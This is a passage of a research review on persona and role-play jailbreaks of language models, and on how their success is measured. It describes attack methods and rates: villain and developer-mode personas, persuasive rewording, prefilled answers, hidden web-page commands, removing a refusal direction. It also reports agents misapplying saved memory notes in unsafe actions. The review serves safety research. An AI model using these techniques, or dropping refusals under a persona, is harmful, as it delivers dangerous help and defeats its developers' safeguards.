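On GPT-4o, the single message succeeded 75% of the time. Sending the messages in sequence raised this to 88% with manual memory, where the history is pasted in, and 95% with state-based memory. On Llama, the single message succeeded 20% of the time, and the sequence succeeded 5% of the time with manual memory and 35% with state-based memory. The 95% rate therefore applies only to GPT-4o with state-based memory. Park and colleagues suggest that the sequence did worse than the single message on Llama with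 manual memory because Llama's developers had trained it against attacks that pile up examples, which a pasted history resembles.

With 60 questions, the difference between 88% and 95% is only four questions. The measure was also lenient, since it counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success. When the researchers counted only responses that explained the harmful matter in detail, Llama's 35% fell to 20%, about the same as the 18% for the single message. The evidence is stronger that separate steps worked better than one message on GPT-4o, where the stricter count was 63% for one message and 83% or 88% for separate steps, depending on the memory design. It is unclear why the memory design would matter. Park and colleagues think the updating step may have processed the history, but they couldn't inspect GPT-4o's internals to check.

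Saved notes could make an attack last longer by carrying a character, or a standing instruction to answer in a certain way, into a new conversation without the exchanges that produced it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) reviews evidence that malicious content introduced through ordinary interactions can influence future sessions, but notes that this doesn't show how common the problem is in deployed systems.

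Memory can cause problems even without an attacker. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), AI agents wrote notes during harmless sessions and then worked on simulated high-stakes tasks in new sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of episodes when they had the notes, and almost never without them. The agents had recorded sensible preferences and procedures from the earlier sessions, then applied them to tasks they didn't fit. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies the same danger over longer periods, as routine memories accumulate and dilute the cues that might have prompted caution. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models for memories that leak into unrelated tasks or make a chatbot agree more with a user's biases.

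These results concern habits and preferences, and an adversarial persona might behave differently. For example, a model may refuse to save an instruction to ignore its rules. But the results make it plausible that a saved persona would keep its influence, since agents misapplied notes that nobody had designed to mislead them.

### Assigned personas tend to fade

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found that personas weakened over long conversations rather than growing steadily more dangerous, even as text in the character's voice accumulated. They used a system message to give seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues, an interviewer asked the character about itself. In others, the user wanted help with everyday tasks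 such as a shortbread recipe or a trip to Lyon.

The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from before the first turn to the end, and asked test questions at each point. The models' knowledge of their character, their style and their consistency in the role all declined, and their answers grew more like those of the same model with no persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers had fallen by 41%. The decline was steeper in the task dialogues, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length. Every dialogue fitted comfortably within the model's context limit, so running out of room doesn't explain the decline.

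The safety results followed the same pattern. At the start, models with a persona answered more unsafe questions than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of the unsafe questions, approaching the rate of models without a persona. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about causing pain but flatly refused it after 102 rounds. The test set is mild, though, and one of its "unsafe" questions only asks what kind of drug crack is.

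*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) also found that sarcastic personas became less hostile over a conversation and cold ones became warmer, as each model moved back towards its own default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible reasons for such drift. The leading one is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text, so the model's attention mechanism, which weighs earlier words when choosing the next one, gives the prompt less relative weight. The review cites a 2024 experiment in which a model drifted from its instructions within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that model was the older LLaMA-2-70B in conversation with itself.

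### When to expect build-up and when to expect fading

The work on fading is consistent with the work on persona editing, since in both a description in the system prompt lost influence as other text accumulated. The models moved towards their defaults when Luz de Araujo and colleagues filled the conversation with ordinary questions, and towards the opposite personality when Sandhan and colleagues filled it with signs of that personality. The content of the new text probably matters more than the number of turns.

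A persona should therefore grow stronger while the user keeps adding to it and asks for things the character would provide. It should fade if the user describes it once and then asks about recipes and travel plans, much as Qwen's insider-trading character faded when the user asked for ordinary how-to guides. The model's own replies should reinforce whichever character they express, so an early refusal in the Assistant's voice presumably makes the next refusal more likely.

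The fading of personas over a long conversation offers little defence against a quick attack. The dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, whereas Cisco's researchers needed at most five turns. The personas in *Persistent Personas?* were also least safe in the first round. Larger models lost their characters more slowly than smaller ones, which helps a company that wants its tutor to stay in role but may also help an attacker. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test characters written to break rules or users who worked to keep a character going, so applying their result to adversarial personas is partly guesswork.

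A return to the default persona is also only as safe as that default, which can itself drift. *The Assistant Axis* found that models moved away from the Assistant in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but little in coding, over at most 15 turns. Coding sessions can run far longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed one of 9,643 steps and found substantial drift in some models, starting almost immediately in some and after tens of steps in others. One model barely changed. The pattern extended to models from ten organisations. Compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a session to save space, did not reliably reset the drift.

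A persona described once at the start of a long conversation gets weaker as other text accumulates. A product with saved memory may supply the description again at the start of the next conversation, when there is little other text. If a saved persona behaves like the ones in *Persistent Personas?*, it would be strongest in the first few turns of each new chat.

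## Why does a change of character weaken refusal?

A change of character doesn't have to weaken refusal, since a chatbot could play a pirate who refuses to explain how to make a bomb. But it often does, and explanations usually start from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who distinguished two ways safety training can fail.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes two ways safety training can fail. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to stay safe. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can set them against each other, as a DAN prompt does by making refusal a breach of the user's instructions. The second is "mismatched generalization", where the model learned to understand a kind of input during pre-training that its safety training never covered. The standard example is Base64, an encoding that turns text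 into strings of letters and digits. A model may be able to read it without having learned to refuse harmful requests written in it.

A persona could weaken refusal in two ways. When a scene has a crime lord question his chemist, staying in character conflicts with safety, and the scene may also look quite unlike the blunt requests that developers use to teach refusal. The old DAN-style prompts weakly support the second explanation, since GPT-3.5 came to resist the familiar wordings but not slightly changed ones, though a safeguard outside the model may have been responsible.

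### Training for approval

Competing objectives do not explain why a model gives the user's wishes so much weight. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. They argue that this makes approval the model's main goal, ahead of truth or ethical judgement. A prompt exploits this weakness when it sets up a relationship that refusal would damage.

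Many developers now have AI systems do much of the rating, sometimes against a written set of principles. Ackles and Whitson think these methods share the weakness because they still draw on earlier human ratings. They add that an attacker can present refusal as a violation of the principles.

Their evidence is a close reading of one family of jailbreaks, written mainly for Claude, and they acknowledge that not all of their conclusions apply to other kinds. A close reading can show that a prompt applies emotional pressure, but not that the pressure makes the prompt work or that approval training caused the model to comply. The argument also has a gap, because raters can approve of refusals too, and developers use the same kind of training to teach them. Whether that training favours the user over the rules depends on what the raters rewarded. A fair test would train copies of one base model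 in several ways and compare their results on matched prompts with and without the relationship.

### The Assistant Axis

Another explanation is that refusal belongs to the Assistant character, so a model that stops playing the Assistant also stops refusing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it processes text. Each layer, or stage of processing, produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text.

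The researchers drew up 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. They gave three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, five system prompts for each character and the same 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers per character. A judge model identified the answers in which the model had really taken the part. The researchers then averaged the activations over those answers to get one vector, or list of numbers, for each character. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference between the Assistant and the average character:

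a = m − (1/R) × Σ rᵢ

where m is the average activation for the default Assistant, rᵢ is the average for character i, and R is the number of characters the model fully played. To see how Assistant-like a response is, one measures how far its activations lie along a.

This method would produce a direction even if "Assistant-like" did not correspond to anything in the model. So the researchers also ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the character vectors alone. The main direction was much the same. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, with the default Assistant close to the extreme, and ghosts, hermits and bards were at the other. The characters' positions along this direction correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models.

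The axis also seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. Gemma's base version, which has had no post-training, showed nearly the same main directions. When the researchers pushed base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models more often wrote as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. Post-training may therefore build the Assistant largely from human characters that the model has already learned.

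To test the link with jailbreaks, the researchers took 1,100 pairs of persona and harmful question from the collection of Shah and colleagues. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the question alone. The researchers then "steered" the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations at every token, without changing the prompt. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Because only the activations changed, this is evidence of cause as well as correlation. The result led to activation capping, a defence that keeps activations within the Assistant's usual range.

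Steering toward the Assistant mostly led models to give harmless answers rather than refuse, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses, but when steered it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. So the axis affects what advice the character gives, as well as whether it gives any. Steering away from the Assistant raised the share of harmful answers only a little, perhaps because it was already so high.

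A model can also move along the axis without any attack, as it did in the conversations about therapy and philosophy, where other language models played the users. The target model stayed near the Assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits, and moved away when they disclosed distress, demanded a particular literary voice, or pressed it to describe its own inner experience. In one simulated conversation, Qwen drifted far from the Assistant end and encouraged a user's delusion of having discovered a new kind of mind.

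The content of a user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next response would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but hardly predicted how far the model would move from its previous position (R² of 0.10). This is some evidence against the idea that a persona grows stronger simply because text accumulates, although the latest message usually reflects what came before it.

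All three models are mid-sized by current standards, and the researchers tested none that reasons at length before it answers.

### Being like the Assistant and being safe

A model can be unlike the Assistant and still be safe. In a further experiment, *The Assistant Axis* gave the model one of the 275 roles and an innocuous question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. The model's position on the axis after the first turn had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 with the share of second answers that were harmful. Squaring those figures suggests that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end, but far from it their frequency depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally distant from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

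Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, found a much larger effect of the same kind. They took 80 of the fictional characters that Yi and colleagues had sorted into four moral levels, and wrote five harmful requests to suit each one, set in a scene from the character's world. These are the attack success rates for two of their eight models:

| Character | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
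|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 58% | 46% |
| Moral paragon | 16% | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 27% | 27% |
| Egoist | 84% | 78% |
| Villain | 86% | 84% |

A heroic character made both models safer than having no character. Dropping the Assistant character therefore does not seem to be enough to weaken refusal, because heroes would then have raised the attack success rate too. Villains and heroes were given different requests, which may explain part of the contrast, but Qin and colleagues also tested adding only the character's description to the plain request. In that test, paragons lowered the success rate by 18 points on Qwen and 32 on DeepSeek, while villains raised it by 32 and 29.

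Compliance changed most sharply between flawed heroes and egoists, where Yi and colleagues also found the biggest drop in acting quality. Models apparently comply more readily in selfish roles, which they also act less well.

A model can also fail to refuse while its activations are in the Assistant's normal range. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen about obtaining a fake passport after its insider-trading character had faded and its activations had returned to that range, and it refused in only half of the repeated runs. In principle, a developer could train an assistant that had a professional manner but never refused anything. Anthropic, which helped run the research, cautiously concludes that moving away from the Assistant makes it more possible for a model to take on harmful traits. The character it moves towards seems to matter at least as much.

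### Does the model still recognise the harm?

A persona might hide the harm in a request, or it might leave the harm obvious but give the model a reason to comply. To investigate, Qin and colleagues used a judge model to examine the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The judge checked whether the reasoning identified the request as harmful and whether it contained any of eight kinds of excuse from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people justify conduct they would normally condemn.

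In the villain scenarios, the four models that showed their reasoning identified the risk in 69% of cases on average (range 54% to 93%). The most common excuse, at 73%, was that the model had to comply to stay true to the character. Only 4.5% of cases included the excuse that the harm didn't matter because the scene was fictional, which is surprising given how often jailbreakers use fiction as a cover.

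Qin and colleagues call this pattern "knowing but doing", and say that in 92% of the successful villain jailbreaks the model identified the harm and then made the loyalty excuse. Their averages suggest that this overstates how often the model identified the harm. Qwen3 8B made the loyalty excuse in 94% of the villain cases but identified the risk in only 54%, so in at least 40% it made the excuse without identifying the risk. The pattern is common, but some compliance seems to be simply a failure to identify the harm.

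Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model. A judge who saw only the reasoning could predict very accurately whether the model would comply. This shows that the two are linked, but not that the excuse caused the compliance. Examining the model's activations is a more direct test.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a "refusal direction" in a model's activations, a single direction linked to declining requests. Removing it was enough to make models answer harmful requests. This showed that one can disable refusal without removing the model's knowledge or its ability to hold a conversation. Other researchers have since found several independent directions with a similar role, so the single direction is a simplification.

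Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a related direction for harmfulness by comparing activations on harmful requests with activations on harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In most of their models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the request look less harmful. This seems to contradict the "knowing" in "knowing but doing", but jailbreaks that reduced the harm signal more were not consistently more successful. A prompt that cast Qwen1.5 14B as an evil confidant succeeded about 96% of the time, although it reduced the signal comparatively little. Ball and colleagues point out that either of Wei's failure modes could produce this result. The model may detect the harm without this triggering a refusal, or its training to follow instructions may override the refusal.

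The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if the harm signal fades between the request and the answer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form and placed both in four role-play settings, such as a military briefing. They measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless survived the role-play:

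ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

Here r is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, δ is the same difference with role-play, and ⟨δ, r⟩ measures how far δ extends in the direction of r. A score of 1 means the difference along r is as strong with role-play as without it, and 0 means role-play leaves no difference along r.

When role-play overturned a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. When the model still refused, the score at those later tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. So the model continued to distinguish harmful from harmless while it read the request, but much less of the distinction remained where it began to answer. Ball and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They took their main measurement at the last token of the instruction, close to where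 the answer begins, and the reduction was smaller in every model but one when they averaged over the whole text instead.

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations at the start of the answer, and the best settings restored refusal completely. But they chose and tested those settings on the same requests. Related edits also raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points. The models in the main tests were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

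Attacks that don't use personas can also make a model comply without impairing its ability to recognize harmful requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. A classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the models' activations, yet the models still complied with the harmful ones. The supplied words came after the request, so they couldn't have changed how the model processed the request.

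### How much of the effect is the character?

A typical role-play prompt combines a character with a scene, a task and instructions about the form of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three parts: the persona, the scenario, and a closing block of task and output instructions. Averaged over four models, adding the closing instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

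This suggests that people may overestimate how much of a persona prompt's effect comes from the character. But the personas in this experiment were respectable professionals in settings such as academic threat analysis, and in *Knowing-but-Doing*, descriptions of villains had a much larger effect on their own. A professional persona may mainly make the scenario and instructions coherent, while a villain adds a willingness to do harm.

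### Who is speaking?

A model also has to work out which parts of the text to obey. Chat software tags each stretch of text with its source: the system prompt, the user, the assistant's reply, the model's private reasoning, or the output of a tool such as a web browser. These sources are called roles, in a sense unrelated to characters. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority the text has.

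In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect what role the model assigns to each token. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of role tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, so the probe still classified the passage as the model's reasoning when it was tagged as user text. Style also outweighed tags across four models and 200 real conversations, where text in a user's style scored between 76% and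 88% as user text even when it was tagged as tool output.

Simply stating who had written a passage could have the same effect. In a test on agents that read web pages with hidden commands, the attack success rate rose from 2% for commands the probe scored as least like user text to 70% for those it scored as most like user text.

Ye and colleagues did not test personas, so applying their findings to them is an inference. The inference is strongest for prompts that claim a special mode. A model that judges the source of a text by how it sounds may give an announcement of "Developer Mode" more weight than a user's message deserves. It may also have trouble distinguishing an operator's description of a character from a user's imitation of such a description.

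Role confusion explains less about why a model plays an ordinary villain. A user who asks a chatbot to play a poisoner usually sounds like a user, and the model may identify the speaker correctly and still play along. After the model has replied in character several times, it can continue in the same voice without mistaking the source of those replies, since it wrote them itself.

### One mechanism or several?

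Two studies provide conflicting evidence on whether all jailbreaks work through the same internal change. If so, an explanation of personas would also cover ciphers, poems and strings of nonsense characters.

Ball and colleagues tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven models. For each type that worked, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. In the four less protected models, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations during previously successful attacks, most of which were of other types. On Qwen1.5 14B, this stopped almost all of the attacks, while subtracting a random vector of the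 same size left 61% successful.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether it would succeed. Persona-style prompts did well. A Machiavellian character was the most effective method on Ministral 8B, succeeding more than 90% of the time, and a developer-mode prompt was the most effective on Llama 3.1 8B, succeeding 40% of the time. On methods included in their training data, the probes were at least 70% accurate for all five models and more than 80% accurate for three of them. On methods left out of training, their average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing.

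Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, though they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes failed to find. The probes might also fail on a new method simply because some methods succeed far more often than others. A probe can then do well on familiar attacks partly by identifying which method was used, which doesn't help with a method it wasn't trained on.

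Kirch and colleagues were also trying to predict whether jailbreaks would succeed, whereas Ball and colleagues were trying to stop successful ones from working. Subtracting a jailbreak vector partly restores the harm signal, which could make the model refuse regardless of what had weakened the signal. When Ball and colleagues removed the harm component from their vectors, subtracting the remainder was much less effective. On Vicuna 13B, for instance, 48% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 2% when the full vectors were used. But 48% is well below the original 100%, so the jailbreaks must have had something else in common too.

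The findings are compatible if different attacks begin differently but lead to a similar failure, in which too little of the harm signal remains when the model starts to answer. A villain persona might cause this by making compliance part of the character, and a cipher by putting the request in a form that safety training didn't cover. This would explain why one intervention can block many attacks even though a predictor trained on some of them misses others. It is still a conjecture, because Chowdhury and colleagues compared the request with the start of the answer only in role-play. Ball and colleagues tracked the harm signal across the end of the instruction for each type of jailbreak. In most models it was lower there than without a jailbreak, but the size of the drop had no clear relation to how often that type succeeded.

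## How is success measured, and what do the numbers mean?

Every success rate quoted so far depends on a judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response gave the attacker something forbidden. Researchers report three main figures. The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines to answer. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts whose response the judge counts as harmful compliance:

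ASR = attempts judged successful / all attempts

With a graded harm score, researchers rate each response on a scale, for example from 1 (harmless) to 5 (as harmful as possible), instead of marking it yes or no, and then average the scores.

Counting every response that isn't a refusal as a success can give the wrong result, because a model can avoid a request by changing the subject or giving safe advice. It can also begin with an apology and then answer anyway. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaking and found that most of them measured attacks only by attack success rate (ASR).

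### Fewer refusals, but not more harm

The refusal rate and the ASR can differ greatly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, which tested automatically written personas. They wanted descriptions unrelated to any particular request, so that one persona could be used with all of them. They started with 35 characters from novels and films, removed names and background, and had a program recombine and reword the descriptions over 40 generations, keeping those that produced the fewest refusals.

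The researchers then put the best persona in the system prompt and tested it on requests that the program had not used. A classifier counted refusals. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was safe and gave it a harm score from 1 to 5. These are the results when GPT-4o-mini was also the target, on 520 harmful requests from a widely used collection called AdvBench:

| Attack | Refusal rate | ASR | Mean harm score |
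|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 4.8% | 1.10 |
| Persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.22 |
| Persuasive rewording | 59.8% | 48.1% | 3.10 |
| Persuasive rewording and persona | 0.8% | 68.1% | 3.13 |
| Arabic transliteration | 74.6% | 42.5% | 2.16 |
| Arabic transliteration and persona | 1.2% | 68.1% | 2.21 |

The persona almost eliminated refusals, but the share of harmful answers barely changed. At least 93% of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful. GPT-4o responded similarly to a persona evolved for it. Its refusals fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, while its ASR rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. The paper's abstract leads with the fall in refusals, so someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the persona had broken the models' safety training.

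Adding the persona to another attack made much more difference. The success rate of persuasive rewording, which presents the request with arguments for answering it, rose from 48.1% to 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and the other method then gets the harmful content. This is plausible and fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that the task instructions in a role-play prompt can matter more than the character.

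The combination looks less impressive when measured by harm scores, though. The share of responses judged harmful rose by 20 percentage points, but the average score rose by only 0.03. If the persona had simply turned refusals scoring 1 into answers scoring 4, the average would have risen by about 0.6. Perhaps the additional harmful answers were mild, or the persona made some of the other answers milder. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts may also not have matched its scores.

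The researchers also evolved a persona by selecting for high ASR instead of low refusals. On prompts from another benchmark, TrustLLM, this persona had an ASR of 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the persona selected on refusals, even though the model refused more often with it (23.7% against 3.4%). But it didn't help persuasive rewording, which had an ASR of 44.1% alone and 43.7% with the persona. So the persona that best suppresses refusals may be poor at getting harmful answers, and the persona that works best on its own may add nothing to another attack. Some of the 45.1% may also reflect answers that a different judge wouldn't count as successes, since GPT-4o-mini both guided the selection and graded the result.

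### The need for a baseline

The TrustLLM prompts had an attack success rate (ASR) of 28.8% with the persona and 22.5% without it. The persona added 6.3 percentage points, so most of the successes would probably have occurred anyway.

The baseline is high partly because the TrustLLM prompts are themselves jailbreaks. Comparing the same prompts with and without a persona is the right way to measure what the persona adds, but measuring the effect of the whole attack would also require results for the plain harmful requests, without the jailbreak wording. The baseline may also be high because the requests are too easy, like the many in Shen and colleagues' set that GPT-3.5 answered without a jailbreak.

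### One attempt or many

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore sampled ten responses to every prompt in their study of transfer between models. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and they summarised the scores in two ways, which they call strength and success:

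strength = (1/m) × Σ sⱼ

success = max(s₁, …, sₘ)

Here sⱼ is the score of response j, and m is the number of responses. Strength is the mean score and success is the maximum. Suppose nine of the ten responses score 0 and one scores 0.9. The mean is 0.09 and the maximum is 0.9. Angell and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if the maximum reaches 0.5, so this one succeeds. A prompt whose ten responses all scored 0.4 would fail, although its mean is more than four times as high.

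The better figure depends on the danger. The mean is roughly what someone can expect from a single try. The maximum is more relevant for instructions that an attacker needs only once, although the attacker still has to recognise the good answer among the ten.

Many published success rates work like the maximum. Researchers allow several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out, this can raise the rate without improving the attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

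1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate when there is no attack at all. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When they made each request once, none of their three judges counted any successes. When they made each request 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests, and the researchers found one for 42% in their own informal reading. A study that tries each request 100 times with a persona should therefore also try it 100 times without one.

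The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks more effective. On Vicuna 7B, another small open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues compared a program that rewrites requests with an attack that sets them inside a many-layered science-fiction story. The program succeeded on 64% of requests and the story on 32%, but the program was allowed up to 25 responses from the model and the story only one. When each was allowed up to five, the story succeeded on 66% and the program on 16%. In the second comparison, the researchers also reduced the program's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

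An average attack success rate (ASR) of 50% could mean that an attack works half the time on every request, or that it always works on half the requests and never on the rest. Xu and colleagues distinguish these cases by repeating the attack on each request and taking the standard deviation of the per-request success rates. The standard deviation would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

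### How judges make mistakes

The simplest judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a success. This works badly for persona attacks, because a character may avoid a question without using such phrases. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows a reply in which the model cackles like a villain and agrees to help, but then only breaks the request into fragments. Two earlier automatic judges rated this reply fully jailbroken.

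Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of requests and a judge, to correct this sort of exaggeration. An earlier paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly's team tried to reproduce this result, the full answers were generally empty or incoherent. The team also found bad questions in existing tests. For instance, Shen and colleagues' set includes "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any symptoms. StrongREJECT has 313 requests that leading models refused and whose answers people can check.

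Its judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so the final score for a refusal is always 0. A willing reply that is completely vague and unconvincing also scores 0. If a willing reply gets 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing, these become 0.75 and 0.5, and the final score is their average, 0.625.

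Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human score by 0.484, an earlier judge based on GPT-4 overestimated it by 0.208, and StrongREJECT overestimated it by only 0.012. OpenAI's moderation tool underestimated it by 0.161, which is unsurprising because the tool looks for objectionable content and a dangerous answer can be politely worded.

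Studies from 2026 show that the choice of judge can still determine the result. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, the ASR was 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Of the 50 final Vicuna responses they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. Judges can also miss successes. For the science-fiction attack, the ASR was 0% with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the Qwen3 judge. If some judges have trouble recognising harmful content in fiction, role-play studies could underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

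*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) found that switching the judge model, while keeping its instructions the same, changed one attack's success rate from 6% to 88%. In one example, a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on other people's devices. The model answers "Certainly" but then explains how to investigate a compromised wallet, and a judge counts this as a success. The paper proposes showing a language model only the response and having it infer what request the response would answer. If the inferred request doesn't match the original, the attack is counted as a failure. This reduced the gap between judges from 82 percentage points to 12, though the method misses some real successes.

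Some published figures show signs of the problem. On the TrustLLM prompts, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini refused 92.8% of the time under one older attack, but that the attack succeeded 47.9% of the time. At least 40% of the responses must have counted as both refusals and successes. Some may have opened with a refusal and then given harmful information, but it is hard to believe that so many did. The classifier or the judge probably made many mistakes.

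GPT-4o-mini, the judge Zhang and colleagues used, has done badly elsewhere. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judge models with human labels on 300 jailbreak conversations. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 66%, which combines the share of real violations a judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. The best of the three scored 86%. *ATTCK-R* used different judge instructions and different conversations, so we can't infer from its results how often GPT-4o-mini was wrong in Zhang and colleagues' study.

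False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, the measured ASR will be about 5% even for an attack that never works. The 4.8% and 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini could both be mostly false alarms. Taking the maximum over many responses makes this worse. If errors are independent at the same 5% rate, ten harmless responses have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success.

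### Are judges any better than chance?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that automatic judges are close to useless for measuring attacks. The researchers obtained human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models and tested four judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. The judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

However, another automatic judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already labelled every response in the study as harmful. The researchers filtered the responses this way to save money, since most attacks fail and people would otherwise have spent their time labelling obvious refusals. Every harmless response in the study was therefore one that an automatic judge had already misclassified, so the result shows how badly judges do on such cases rather than how often they are wrong overall.

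The study also proposes correcting the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. A reported 60% would become 30% if precision were 50%. In the paper's main illustration, an attack that samples a large number of responses went from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. The correction requires an accurate estimate of precision, and the paper's own figures for precision are inconsistent. It reports that people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful and gives this share as 78%, but it is 22%.

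*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much more favourable results from testing six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best judge was JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. Judges that gave a single overall verdict generally did worse. One agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Only 73 of the 330 responses in that set were real successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time.

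Mu's responses came from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the first set has the same creators as JADES. Still, the two studies don't necessarily conflict. A structured judge can be fairly accurate on a mix of responses but do poorly on those selected because another judge had flagged them. An attack that tries thousands of responses and keeps the one a judge scores highest also selects responses by a judge's verdict.

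Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Franco's rule that four of five judges must rate an answer harmful should reduce false alarms, but it can't remove errors that the judges share.

### Are the answers any use?

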